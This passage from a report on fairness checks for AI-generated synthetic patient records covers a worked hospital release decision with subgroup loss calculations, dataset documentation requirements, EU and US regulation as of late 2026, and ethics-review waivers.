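Suppose the check takes one month, a flaw would go unnoticed for two years, and a flawed tool does as much harm each month as a sound tool does good. The check is then worth the delay if the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 24, or about 4%. If the check catches only half of all flaws, the threshold rises to about 8%. GPT-4 got the demographic mix wrong for all 18 diseases in its first audit, so a developer has little reason to assume the risk in an untested dataset is that low.

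### Stricter checks for riskier uses

By the same calculation, a quick check is the better choice when a mistake would do almost no harm. The table lists a proposed standard for each use, based on how that use can go wrong.

| Use | Subgroup evidence needed | Result that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Every group, age and code that the software must handle, including unusual combinations | A required group is missing, or someone cites the test as proof of clinical accuracy |
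| Teaching | Representation gaps across the whole set of cases, swapped pairs, and a review by clinicians and patients | A group dominates or disappears without a medical reason, or a swap changes a patient's behaviour or character |
| Training a clinical model | Errors on real patients in each group, compared with a model trained on real records | The loss in any planned group could exceed a limit set in advance |
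| Testing a clinical model | Evidence that models make similar errors on generated and real patients in each group | The generated patients hide a failure that real patients reveal |
| Supporting a regulatory submission | The evidence for training or testing, plus results on real patients from other hospitals | A claim about any group rests on generated patients alone |

The proportions of different patient groups hardly matter for software testing. A program that crashes on a 104-year-old patient will crash whether such patients make up 1% of the test records or 20%. Teaching needs more care, but a teacher who knows the data are skewed can choose different cases.

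Testing a clinical model requires better data than training one, because flaws in the test records may stay hidden until the model is in use. Testing the model on real patients can expose flaws in the training records before then.

A developer can check a generated test set by running several models on it and on real patient records and comparing the results, but this requires the real data that the generated set was meant to replace. Generated records are therefore more useful as an addition to a test on real data, for example to supply rare cases or pairs of records that differ only in one attribute, such as the patient's sex.

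### A worked release decision

The invented hospital from earlier should have rejected its first dataset, because the model trained on it missed half of the heart attacks in older women. Suppose its developers correct the symptoms and heart attack rate for older women, generate new records and retrain the model. They then test it on 6,000 real patients from the past two years.

The hospital has to decide how large a gap it will accept before it looks at the results. The audits' thresholds of 10 and 20 percentage points are arguably arbitrary, since neither is based on how a gap would affect patients.

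The hospital instead bases its limit on how many more heart attacks its doctors would miss. Their usual tests find nine in ten of the heart attacks that the model misses, so if the model catches five percentage points fewer, doctors will miss about five more in every 1,000. Doctors and patient representatives agree to accept no more than that in exchange for keeping real records private. Another hospital might choose a limit of three points or eight. The limit is still a judgement, but people can debate it in terms of missed diagnoses, and setting it in advance stops anyone from adjusting it to fit the results.

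For each group, let *n* be the number of heart attacks, *r* the number caught only by the model trained on real records and *s* the number caught only by the one trained on generated records. The loss and its 95% margin of error are

loss = (*r* − *s*) / *n*

margin = 1.96 × √(*r* + *s* − (*r* − *s*)² / *n*) / *n*

| Group | Heart attacks (*n*) | Caught, real training | Caught, generated training | *r* | *s* | Loss in points (95% range) |
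|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 65 and over | 360 | 78% | 75% | 22 | 11 | 3.1 (−0.1 to 6.2) |
| Women under 65 | 156 | 77% | 75% | 9 | 6 | 1.9 (−2.9 to 6.8) |
| Men 65 and over | 288 | 80% | 81% | 10 | 12 | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.5) |
| Men under 65 | 408 | 79% | 78% | 15 | 13 | 0.5 (−2.1 to 3.0) |

Although every estimated loss is below five points, the true loss could plausibly be 6.2 points for older women and 6.8 for younger women. The dataset passes for men, but the result for women is inconclusive, so the hospital should not yet release it for training.

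If the loss among older women stayed at 3.1 points, the hospital would need about 920 heart attacks in that group, or five years of records, to bring the top of the range below five points. Improving the generator again is probably quicker. Meanwhile, the hospital can use the dataset to test software, or run the model in the background without showing doctors its results.

Real data is biased too, so the hospital compares the new model with one trained on real records rather than with a perfect one. If generated records produced a better model for older women, the hospital should prefer them. But if the hospital relied on this comparison alone, it would approve a poor dataset whenever the real records were just as poor. It therefore also needs a minimum standard, such as detecting 70% of heart attacks in every group.

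Some groups are too small to judge. Suppose seven of the 1,212 heart attacks were in Native American patients, and both models caught the same ones. That result would still be compatible with a true loss of up to 41 points. The hospital should record this group as untested. Withholding a useful tool from these patients altogether could also be unfair, but if the hospital goes on to use the model, it should keep giving them the usual tests whatever the model predicts, and count the model's errors as more of these patients arrive.

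Susser and colleagues warn that there may be too little real data on rare conditions even to set a benchmark. They suggest letting the communities likely to be affected preview a proposal to create or use synthetic data.

### What should travel with the dataset

People copy and merge datasets without ever speaking to the developer, so the evidence has to travel with the records. The documentation should include:

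- the model, its version and settings, the prompts, and any real records used as examples or for fine-tuning
- the reference population, with its source and year
- any quotas, weights or filters, and the number of records or batches discarded
- each group's share and test results, with margins of error, and a list of the groups nobody could test
- the uses that the evidence supports and those it rules out
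- the changes that require a new check, such as a switch to another model

Each record also needs its own label marking it as generated, because a note about the whole file is easily lost when someone merges the file with real data.

In *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) calls for similar openness about where synthetic data came from and about its biases and privacy risks. It also warns of "intersectional hallucinations", links between attributes such as age, race and sex that don't exist in the source data. WHO considers some of these unavoidable, because a dataset that reproduced every combination exactly would mirror the real records and expose patients. It suggests labelling which combinations match the source data and which don't. For the hospital, that would mean stating whether the records are reliable for older women specifically,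 as well as for women and for older people overall.

The documentation should also explain why the developer chose each test, because there is no standard set. *Standardizing Trust*, from the European research project SYNTHIA, describes a review of 188 publications on synthetic data in the life sciences. The reviewers found 156 evaluation measures, of which 142 appeared in only one field. In *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a 2025 white paper from an industry and research group, Yalic calls for shared benchmarks.

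The STANDING Together recommendations, a 2024 international consensus on diversity in health datasets, are a starting point. Under these recommendations, people who publish a dataset should document which groups it includes, which are missing and what biases are known. People who use the dataset should check how their work might affect groups at risk of harm. This advice suits generated records as well as real ones.

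### What the rules require in December 2026

No EU or US rule appears to set a specific fairness test for generated health records. The closest is Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The data used to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and work to prevent and reduce them. By implication, these duties cover generated records used to build or test such a device.

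The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. Devices already on the market on that date are exempt unless the manufacturer significantly changes their design. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit some duties, including those on data, where device law already gives equal protection.

In exceptional cases and with strict safeguards, a new Article 4a in the same regulation lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. One condition is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", wouldn't be effective for this. Someone testing whether generated patients resemble real ones should often be able to meet this condition, because generating more patients wouldn't show whether they do. The article doesn't itself require such tests.

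These rules may change again. The Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). A progress report from the Council of the EU (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected date for the European Parliament to vote on its position, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the vote would take place in December.

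In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding draft guidance on AI devices. The draft recommends that device labelling describe the source and demographics of the data used to develop the model, and how well the device works in important subgroups. By implication, this covers generated records used as development data. The draft also recommends that labelling describe how experts determined the correct diagnosis. In a generated record, the diagnosis may just be what the language model wrote, so a developer would need to explain who checked it.

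The draft also recommends planning the subgroup analysis in advance and testing the device on data from sites that didn't supply the training data, according to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*. Generated patients don't come from any clinical site, so their data seem like a poor substitute in that test.

The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Guidance* (Chen, 2026). In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

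Two other US rules, both from 2024, apply to tools that developers build with generated records, but not to the records themselves. Under the health non-discrimination rule, providers that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Providers could miss a tool that lacks those inputs but has learned a bias from other columns in skewed records, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

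The second rule requires developers of certified health record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including how representative the training data was. The US health department proposed removing this requirement in December 2025, so developers should check its current status.

PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* describes how the foundation worked with a group of experts and the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), on regulatory considerations for synthetic data in AI and medical devices. These considerations explicitly address synthetic data, but they are advice rather than law.

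### When ethics boards waive review

In September 2025, Nature's *Synthetic data can benefit medical research* reported that some universities and research institutions were waiving ethics review for studies that use synthetic data in place of human data. In Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data*, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis say they don't need the ethics board's approval for each new study. Their system makes a synthetic copy of real patients' data, which is different from asking a language model to generate patients from a prompt alone.

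Waiving ethics review makes some sense if the main risk is to the people whose records went into the generator, because synthetic data makes them harder to identify. But the patients most at risk from biased records are those whose care later depends on the data. They were never participants in the study, so removing names doesn't protect them. Even a full ethics review might miss this risk if the board looked only at privacy and consent.

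The extent of an ethics board's authority is also unclear. Susser and colleagues point out that creating or using synthetic data may not count as research on human subjects under US federal rules. WHO argues that researchers should use synthetic data to strengthen privacy and never to escape oversight, and that a generative model used to produce it needs extra scrutiny. But WHO also notes that companies may treat work on an algorithm as product development and never send it to an ethics board.

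A hospital that waives ethics review can still require a fairness check before it releases or accepts a dataset. The committee that controls access to its patient data could do this. It would need the power to refuse and someone who understands the statistics.
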